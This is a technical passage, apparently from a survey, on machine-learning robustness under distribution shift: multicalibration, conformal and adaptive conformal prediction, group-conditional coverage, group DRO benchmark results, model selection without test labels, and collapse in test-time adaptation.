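Suppose w(x) is a sum of fixed numbers a_g over the groups that contain x. Suppose also that for every group g, the survey average of y − f(x), counted as zero outside g, is at most ε in absolute value. Then the error in the town's average is at most ε · Σ_g |a_g|. For a new mixture of disjoint groups, a_g is the ratio of the group's new share to its old one. If the shares of two groups change from 90/10 to 10/90, the ratios are 1/9 and 9, so with an ε of 0.5 percentage points, the error in the new average can be up to 4.6 points.

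The argument uses only each group's average error, not individual predicted values. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that controlling these averages is therefore enough, a property called multi-accuracy that is weaker than multicalibration. It adds that if the class of reweighting functions does not contain the true ratio, the predictor's estimate is still competitive with the best reweighting in the class, though that reweighting may be poor. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result from averages to multicalibration itself, which also partly carries over to the new population. These results all assume covariate shift, so their guarantees do not apply if the illness becomes more common among people with the same recorded features.

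### Calibration in a stream

When labels arrive after each prediction, a learner can aim for multicalibration on any sequence of data. Each group's error is computed by summing the differences p_t − y_t between prediction and label over the group's rounds that share a prediction, taking the absolute value, and adding these values across all the predictions used. Lee and colleagues derive online multicalibration algorithms from the same minimax argument that gives low group regret.

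That argument lets us treat the learner as if it knew each label's probability in advance. It could then predict that probability rounded to a multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds at most T/m to the error. Each of the m values is used about T/m times, so chance adds about √(T/m) per value and √(mT) in total. The two parts are equal at m = T^(1/3), which gives an error of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

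*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no learner can beat this rate, even with only three disjoint groups, if group membership may depend on the prediction. In the hard case, the input reveals the label's true probability, and the three groups are the rounds where the prediction is well above that probability, well below it, or close to it. Without groups, a learner can do very slightly better than T^(2/3) by misstating probabilities so that errors cancel. The three groups prevent this because overstatements and understatements are counted separately.

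This lower bound does not apply to a fixed number k of groups that depend only on the input, such as hospitals or age bands. The learner can run a separate calibration algorithm for every combination of memberships, which multiplies the error bound by up to 2^k. The T^(2/3) lower bound applies again, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of groups grows like (log T)^3.

### Prediction sets and exchangeable data

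A prediction set is a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction builds these sets around any predictor. In a simple version for numerical labels, the developer computes the score |y − ŷ| on n labelled examples kept out of training, where y is the true label and ŷ is the prediction. The set for a new input is ŷ ± r, where r is the ⌈(1 − α)n⌉-th smallest score and α is the target miss rate.

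The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the examples would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. With 99 examples and α = 10%, r is the 90th smallest score, and the new score is at most r with probability 90/100.

A change of mixture breaks exchangeability. Suppose r misses 5% of labels in group A and 55% in group B. If 90% of cases come from A and 10% from B, the overall miss rate is the guaranteed 10%, but if the shares are reversed, it rises to 50%. The miss rate is the average of a loss that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in the mixture like any other risk.

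If the developer can estimate the new group shares, reweighting the scores restores the overall coverage rate (see Estimating the current group mixture from unlabelled data). Alternatively, the developer can ensure 90% coverage in every group, so that 90% coverage holds for every mixture of those groups. Disjoint groups can each have their own r. For overlapping groups, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) achieves a coverage error of order 1/√n_G, the best possible rate, where n_G is the average number of examples per group. The method also allows groups defined partly by the label.

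Rare groups remain difficult. A bound in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits a group's shortfall in coverage to

(4/p_g) · (√((k/n) log(n/k)) + t),

where p_g is the group's share and t is a small allowance for bad luck. With 20 groups, 10,000 examples and p_g = 10%, this is over 400%, so it guarantees nothing, although the paper goes on to sharpen it.

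### Adaptive conformal inference

If the label arrives after each prediction, the learner can correct the size of its sets as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α by a level α_t and build each set from the (1 − α_t)-quantile of the scores. A lower α_t gives a wider set. With err_t equal to 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, the update is

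α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If α_t is below 0, the set contains every possible label, so a miss is impossible and the level rises. If α_t is above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the level falls. Each step is shorter than γ, so α_t always lies between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

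α_{T+1} − α_1 = γT · (α − average miss rate),

and therefore

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT).

With α_1 = α = 10%, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the right side is 0.95/50 = 0.019. The average miss rate must therefore lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, however the data arise, even if an adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the label.

This guarantee is so general that even a useless method can satisfy it. For example, a method that gives the set of all labels in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth misses exactly 10% of the time. The bound is also tighter for larger steps, but large steps make the sets erratic. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower α_t from 0.1 to −0.035, so the next set contains every label. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which gives an uninformative bound of 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

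In those experiments they predicted the volatility of share prices. The adaptive sets' coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows, while fixed-level sets failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. If the scores are distributed smoothly enough, their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds coverage over shorter periods even when the size of the shift is unknown.

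The width of the prediction sets depends mostly on the underlying predictor. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) simulates an abrupt change with a 90% coverage target. Adaptive conformal inference covered 91% to 96% of labels when combined with four standard online predictors, with average widths from 3.9 to 6.3. With a predictor that revises its earlier predictions as new data arrive, it covered 90.5% with an average width of 2.9.

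### Why the average is not enough

Adaptive conformal inference uses the same level for every group. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, miss rates of 5% in A and 55% in B average to 10%, which meets a guarantee of 10% overall. If the shares reverse, the learner widens its sets until the average is 10% again, perhaps with 1% in A and 11% in B. How well the sets cover B therefore depends on how common B is. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that if a group's share equals the target miss rate, the sets can miss that group every time and still meet the target.

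*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret does not imply coverage, so using an algorithm with low group regret would not be a sufficient remedy. Regret here is measured by the pinball loss, a convex loss that quantiles minimise. It penalises thresholds that are too low or too high at rates that depend on the target coverage. Suppose the target is 50% and the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1. A learner that alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 misses every time. Its regret is still negative, because it is off by only 0.1 per round, while the best fixed threshold is off by 0.25 on average.

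The same failure occurs with independent data if the next score can be inferred from the groups. Ramalingam and colleagues show that a stronger condition, low swap regret, does give coverage when the scores are spread out smoothly. For each threshold the learner used, swap regret takes the rounds where it was used and compares it with the best replacement on those rounds.

### Coverage in every group

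Ramalingam and colleagues also extend adaptive conformal inference to overlapping groups. The learner keeps a number θ_g for each group, starting at zero, and repeats two steps.

1. Look up the groups of the new input and set the threshold r_t to the sum of their θ_g.
2. When the label arrives, raise each of those θ_g by η(1 − α) after a miss, or lower it by ηα after a hit.

After T rounds, θ_g equals η times the number of misses in g minus the number allowed, so

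|miss rate in g − α| = |θ_g| / (ηT_g),

where T_g is the number of rounds that belong to g. The coverage error therefore vanishes if θ_g grows more slowly than T_g. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) derives a general form of this principle for gradient descent.

With disjoint groups and scores between 0 and 1, θ_g stays between −ηα and 1 + η(1 − α), as in the one-group case. At η = 1 and α = 10%, a group with 2,500 rounds has a coverage error of at most 0.08 points. With overlapping groups, one θ_g can become very large and another very negative while their sum stays moderate. Ramalingam and colleagues bound the sum of the squared θ_g instead. A miss happens only when r_t is below 1, so each miss adds at most η²(1 − α)²k + 2η(1 − α) to that sum. This gives a coverage error of order √(kT)/T_g at η = 1, or about 9 points for the same group when T = 10,000 and k = 4.

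They prove that θ_g can grow like √T, but the proof covers only this algorithm and requires fractional membership. In their example there is one group, every score is 1, and membership in round t is about 1/(2√t). The threshold stays near (1 − α)/2, so the learner misses in every round. The example is less severe than it seems, because membership over ten thousand rounds adds up to only about 100. For yes/no groups they conjecture that θ_g grows far more slowly, and in their experiments it stayed below a small constant.

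Bharti and colleagues remove the step size. Their algorithm, POGO, plays a betting game for each group, starting with wealth 1/k. Let m be the group's miss rate so far, slightly smoothed. The learner bets a fraction β = (m − α)/(α(1 − α)) of the group's wealth that the next label will be a miss, and sets θ_g to the amount of the bet. At α = 10% and m = 20%, a miss doubles the wealth and a hit reduces it by 11%. A run of misses therefore makes the threshold grow exponentially until the sets are wide enough. The coverage error is of order

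(log(kT) + √(αT_g log(kT))) / T_g.

The table compares the bounds for T = 10,000, α = 10%, η = 1 and scores between 0 and 1. The normalised version comes from Lyu and Cheung, and its figures leave out constants. Its bound can stop growing with T, much as Ramalingam and colleagues conjectured for the original, but it then includes a factor of 2^(k+1).

| Method | 4 groups, T_g = 2,500 | 100 groups, T_g = 2,500 | 4 groups, T_g = 100 |
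|---|---|---|---|
| Group-conditional adaptive inference | 9% | 36% | Over 100% |
| Normalised version | 3% | 65% | 64% |
| POGO | 4% | 4% | 32% |

As with group regret, none of these bounds depends on V_T. The bounds are still weak for a rare group, but POGO's depends mainly on the number of rounds in which the group appears rather than on T.

Ramalingam and colleagues tested their method on predicted incomes for about 53,000 people in the US census, first from California and then from Pennsylvania, with groups for race and sex. Coverage in each group approached the 90% target much faster than with an older method, which did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups.

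Bharti and colleagues simulated 50 groups over 50,000 rounds. Two of the groups each appeared in 5% of rounds, and their scores fluctuated over time. With one exception, the group-conditional methods kept coverage in the worst group within 3 percentage points of targets between 90% and 99%. A method that controls only average coverage covered at most 70% in some groups, although the simulations were designed to make such methods fail. When the scores of one rare group jumped partway through, a step size of 0.01, which had worked well before, still gave adequate coverage but produced long runs of misses. POGO kept these runs short. POGO's advantage was smaller on real data. Its intervals for lengths of stay in intensive care, grouped by race, insurance and sex, and for share prices were slightly narrower than those of the competing methods, but their coverage fell 1 to 2 points short of the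 target.

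## What experiments on real shifts show

Nobody can certify that a large neural network meets the conditions of the group DRO guarantee, so the evidence for group DRO on such networks comes from experiments. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with them, except on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound.

### Group DRO on large networks

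*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses three datasets in which an attribute usually, but not always, goes with the label. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. Each combination of label and attribute is a group. The smallest group has 56 training examples in Waterbirds, 1,387 in CelebA and 1,521 in MultiNLI.

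The table gives accuracy on the worst test group, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods classify at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so it hardly matters how the adversary weights the groups. Both methods fit the training examples from small groups but generalise poorly to new members of those groups. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising the data, so it has to trade one group's training loss against another's, and the choice of objective starts to matter.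 Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there even with standard regularisation.

Small groups still have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

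Sampling every group equally often is simpler than group DRO. After tuning, it reached worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On these image datasets, it achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM without the two-player game. On MultiNLI, however, it reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

### Twenty methods and four kinds of shift

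Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In the main comparison no method had attribute labels, so group DRO used the classes as its groups. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM and 64.5% for group DRO. The two best methods, at 66.2% and 66.1%, train a network in the ordinary way and then retrain only its final classifier on balanced data. These averages depend heavily on a few datasets. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, accounts for 2.8 points of the best method's 6.3-point lead over ERM.

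The benefit also depends on the kind of shift. Rebalancing the classifier added 8.1 points where an attribute was misleadingly correlated with the label and 11.9 where some classes were rare. It added nothing where some attributes were merely rare, and reduced performance by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training. The last result is consistent with the theory, because reweighting the training groups can't add a missing group.

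Minimising CVaR, which needs no group labels, averaged 57.8%, lower than ERM. On MultiNLI it scored 48.2% against ERM's 66.4%. This may be because CVaR focuses on noisy labels and on hypothetical groups made up of mistakes, the objections raised earlier, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy tends to go with lower worst-case precision. A model that flags more patients will miss fewer sick people in the worst group, but more of the people it flags will be healthy, which could cancel much of the benefit in a clinic.

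Another option is to change the training data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how the groups' training shares affect robustness, and cites earlier work in which equal shares were not the best choice. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed set of weights reproduces the group DRO solution. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem, and for non-convex losses they may not exist. Language model developers face a similar decision about how much code, web text and conversation to include. The results for classifiers give them a reason to test equal shares rather than assume they are safe, but don't settle the decision, because a language model has many later uses and no single worst-group accuracy.

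### New domains and a well-tuned baseline

The standard reference for domains absent from training is DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each of nine methods. Across seven image datasets, they trained 45,900 networks. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best alternative 67.2% and group DRO 65.5%. On the four datasets where they compared it with earlier publications, their ERM beat the best published method by 0.8 to 2 points. They suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this, which suggests that earlier papers had compared new methods with a weak version of ERM.

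In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, between hospitals, cameras, countries or users. Four of the datasets show the pattern.

| Dataset and measure | What is new in the test data | ERM without shift | ERM with shift | Group DRO with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | Only the groups' shares | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
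| Camelyon17, accuracy | The hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | The cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | The years, and the regions' shares | 48.6% | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Group DRO helped only on CivilComments, a set of online comments and the only one of the ten datasets where every test group occurs in training. On the others, the guarantee for mixtures of known groups does not apply, and the method did no better than ERM. Two methods that encourage the network to use the same features in every domain also did well on CivilComments, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to extra sampling of the rare groups in their implementation.

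WILDS can't show how often real shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which ERM's performance dropped. They list several datasets they left out because performance didn't drop, including restaurant and business reviews by new users and product reviews from new categories.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied shifts over time in *Wild-Time* by training models on data from before a cut-off date and testing them on later data. ERM's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 79.5% at classifying school portraits by gender, and from 58.1% to 54.1% at recognising land use in satellite images. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops listed for the six tasks average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores.

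None of the 13 methods was consistently better than ERM. Group DRO, with overlapping time periods as its groups, scored higher than ERM on predicting hospital mortality (76.9 against 72.9, where 50 is chance) but lower on assigning preprints to research fields (39.1% against 45.9%). Training on each period in chronological order reached 50.3% on the preprints but only 44.3% on the satellite images, ten points below ERM. Most of the other methods tested on the satellite images also trained period by period and scored about the same, so their low scores may be due to the order of training rather than their objectives.

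*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) confirms the earlier finding on phone sensor data. No alternative objective significantly beat ERM, and several methods were significantly worse. The largest average gain was 0.8 points.

The exception is *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* by Dong, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained 7,402 networks on combinations of inputs such as video, sound and text, and describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but their averages suggest larger gains. Three of the eight specialised methods beat ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs. One of them, MOOSA, gains 3.5 points on average, ranging from 1.0 on sentiment analysis to 8.3 on diagnosing motor faults. It adds training tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another.

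The ten results are not independent, because eight of them reuse the same two datasets. The ranking of methods also varies greatly between tasks. The method that scores highest on kitchen videos with sound comes last on motors, just below ERM. A network trained on the test motors reaches 99.9%, compared with 78.2% for MOOSA. Still, it is too strong to conclude that nothing beats tuned ERM on this kind of data.

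Large pretrained models have changed what the older image benchmarks measure. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the DomainBed version of ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports averages of up to 98.6% for a classifier that uses features from pretrained models along with information about the image's style. The style information usually helped, but only marginally for the largest models.

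These scores may not be evidence of generalisation to new domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated and that CLIP scores well on them without further training. It suggests that similar images may have been in CLIP's pretraining data. For example, sketches are not really a new domain for a model pretrained on many of them.

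### Choosing a model without labels from the test data

Researchers usually choose a method's settings by comparing accuracy on held-out data, but under a shift it is unclear which held-out data to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing it. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains. The second holds out one training domain at a time. The third uses labelled examples from the test domain; they call it an "oracle" and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

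| Selection rule | ERM, seven datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The choice of selection rule changes ERM's average by up to five points, while the nine methods differ by less than two under the first rule. Most of those five points come from the coloured digits, where invariant risk minimisation (IRM) first showed its advantage. These scores average over three test domains, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures for the reversed colours alone. IRM is far ahead only when the selection rule uses labels from the test domain. In the training domains where colour predicts the class well, a classifier that relies on colour has higher held-out accuracy than an invariant one, so ordinary selection discards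 the invariant classifier.

The same problem affects methods for known and hidden groups. *ProME* (2026) describes how researchers usually use group labels in the validation data to select a model, even when the method trains without them. Sagawa and colleagues also stop training at the point where worst-group validation accuracy is highest. A method described as needing no group labels may therefore do without them only during training.

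Yang and colleagues tested rules for when to stop training without group labels. Stopping when overall validation accuracy was highest lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points across six datasets, compared with the best possible stopping point. On CheXpert the loss was 30.9 points. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average, and this rule needs no labels except the class labels. It should work best when the worst group belongs to a class that is hard to predict. If a class contains one large, easy group and one tiny, hard one, its average accuracy will be a poor measure of accuracy on the tiny group.

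### How many examples decide a worst-group score

A model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least its worst-group accuracy, so experiments that report this measure don't need to simulate different mixtures. But it can depend on very few examples. The standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report for CelebA imply that the worst test group, blond men, has about 180 of the 19,962 test examples.

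On those 180 images, group DRO scored 88.9% with a standard error of 2.3 points, and equal sampling scored 83.3% with a standard error of 2.8. If the errors were independent, the 5.6-point difference would be about one and a half standard errors. Comparing the two methods image by image could be more precise, but these standard errors leave out the variation between training runs. The advantage over ERM, which scored 47.8%, is far too large to be noise.

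NICO++, one of the datasets in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, is a more extreme case. Its 60 classes and six attributes form 360 groups, so its 17,483 test images average about 49 per group. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% on the worst group in all three runs and another scored exactly 25.0%, which suggests that this group contains only a handful of images.

Taking the minimum over many small groups also makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in each of 360 groups of 49 test images. The lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 60% by chance alone. Reporting the size of the worst group next to its score would make this easy to spot.

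Some studies, such as *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), average worst-group scores over several attributes and datasets. The average is less noisy, but it is no longer a guaranteed minimum for every group. For example, worst-group accuracies of 90% and 50% on two datasets average 70%, which is 20 points above the accuracy for the worst group in the second dataset.

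### Updating the model on test inputs

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps updating its own parameters using the unlabelled inputs it receives. The trackers for online label shift do a limited form of this, adjusting only the class shares. Most test-time adaptation methods also try to adapt the network's features. The standard approach, entropy minimisation, repeats three steps.

1. Predict class probabilities p_c for a batch of new inputs.
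2. Compute the entropy −Σ_c p_c log p_c of each prediction, which is low when the model is confident.
3. Change the parameters slightly to lower the average entropy, often using only inputs whose entropy is already low.

*WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this. Many shifts, such as blur or poor light, mostly make the model less confident without changing which class it ranks first, so restoring confidence should do no harm. But the update does not depend on whether the top-ranked class is correct. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) proves that the update raises the probability of the top-ranked class and lowers the total probability of the rest.

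A small calculation shows why an uneven stream is dangerous. With two classes, let s be the model's score for A over B, so that the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A gradient step of size η on the entropy changes s by

η · s · p(1 − p).

Positive scores rise and negative scores fall. Suppose that only a bias b, added to every score, can change, and that inputs from A score 1 + b and inputs from B score −1 + b. At b = 0, an input from A raises b by 0.197η and an input from B lowers it by the same amount. If 90% of the stream comes from A, b initially rises by an average of 0.157η per input. The bias keeps growing, and once it passes 1, inputs from B have positive scores too. The model then labels everything A, and every input raises b further.

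Even a balanced stream can fail in this example, because the scores are so close to zero that any small deviation of b grows. If the scores start at 3 and −3, a balanced stream keeps b near zero, but a stream with 90% from A still ends with everything labelled A.

Batch normalisation, a common network component, adds a second problem because it subtracts each feature's average over the current batch. If a feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, its average over a batch containing only A is +1, and subtracting that average removes the evidence that the inputs are from A.

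*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds that adaptation can fail to help, or do harm, when batches are small, when several shifts are mixed, or when some classes are more common than others in the stream. The paper identifies batch normalisation as a crucial cause. Replacing it with normalisation that does not depend on the rest of the batch helps, but the model can still give every input the same label. The proposed method, SAR, therefore ignores inputs that would cause large parameter changes and looks for parameters around which the loss is flat, so that the remaining bad updates do less damage.

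*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse to the shift itself, which makes clusters of features from different classes merge. Entropy minimisation then compresses the merged cluster into one class. The paper's remedy, which balances how much each predicted class contributes to the updates, worked across its tests on medical and natural images. However, the paper warns that the estimate of the predicted class shares may deteriorate when the true shares are uneven.

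Balancing the predictions themselves would be even worse on some streams. In one test in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), only 50 of 1,000 classes ever appear, so a model forced to predict all 1,000 equally often would be wrong at least 95% of the time. In the paper's other simulated streams, common classes appear 25 to 250 times as often as rare ones. A run counts as collapsed if the model's error on clean images afterwards exceeds 95%.

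Its own method, SCALAR-C, steers the predictions towards a target set of class shares. In these tests the target is the true shares, taken from the simulated stream, which would not be available in deployment. The confusion-matrix method could estimate the shares if nothing else had changed, but the images are also corrupted, so error rates measured on clean images no longer hold. The tests show that correct shares can help adaptation, but they do not show how to obtain them.

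Requesting some labels avoids part of this difficulty. *WISE-ATTA* studies when to request them under a fixed budget, much as QuFUR does for linear regression.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes three partial guarantees for test-time adaptation and concludes that existing theory provides no universal one.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves open |
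|---|---|---|
| AdaNPC | Error on the new data when the model stores test inputs in a memory | The stored labels must be good and nearby inputs must have similar labels |
| Protected TTA | Regret of a betting rule inside its detector of entropy changes | The accuracy of the adapted model |
| Risk monitoring | The rate of false alarms over time | The measured signal must be informative about the true error |

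The survey also cites evidence that prolonged entropy minimisation can undo early gains, so a short successful trial is weak evidence for long deployment.

Even if a regret bound existed, it might not be enough. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that regret measures cumulative performance, while users of these methods care how quickly the model recovers after a shift. A model that fails on every input for 1,000 rounds adds at most 0.01 to its average regret over 100,000 rounds. The paper proposes a separate measure of recovery speed, called recovery complexity.

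### Which assumptions hold on real data

The results can also be used to check the theory's most important assumption, that each group's own distribution stays fixed. The school portraits in Wild-Time violate it if the groups are the classes, which are the two genders. ERM's error on portraits from the training years was 2.0%. If each gender supplied at least a quarter of those portraits, ERM's error on either gender was at most 8%, and a change in the mixture alone could not have lowered accuracy below 92%. Accuracy on later portraits was 79.5%, so the portraits within the classes must have changed. Yao and colleagues point to changing fashions and social norms. The preprints in Wild-Time changed in a similar way, as "neural network attack" moved from papers on computer security to papers on machine learning.

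*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this assumption by changing the distribution within the smallest group. On Waterbirds, the change altered the mix of species in that group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. On CelebA, a method that had scored slightly higher than the paper's own on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The researchers created these changes, so the experiment shows how fragile the methods are but not how often such changes occur.

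Experiments give more support to another assumption, that a single predictor can do well on both the old and the new data. For several WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of the two. On satellite images, its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for a network trained only on the original training data. On wheat-field images, the figures were 63.3% and 49.6%. Good joint predictors therefore exist in these cases, but the training domains alone did not contain enough information to find them.

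Estimating a mixture from unlabelled inputs requires an invertible confusion matrix, which is guaranteed if the classifier is right more than half the time on every class. The tuned group DRO networks of Sagawa and colleagues meet this condition, with at least 77.7% accuracy even in their worst groups. For ERM on CelebA, the matrix may be invertible and still give a wrong estimate. That network recognises only 47.8% of blond men as blond. Suppose it also recognises 85% of blond women and wrongly calls 3% of dark-haired people blond (both figures are invented). If men's share of blond people rises from 7% to 50%, the detection rate for blond people falls from 82% to 66%. A developer who still uses the old rate would estimate the blond share as 16% when it is actually 20%. Using all four combinations of hair colour and gender as groups would remove this error, provided that the detector can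 also distinguish men from women.
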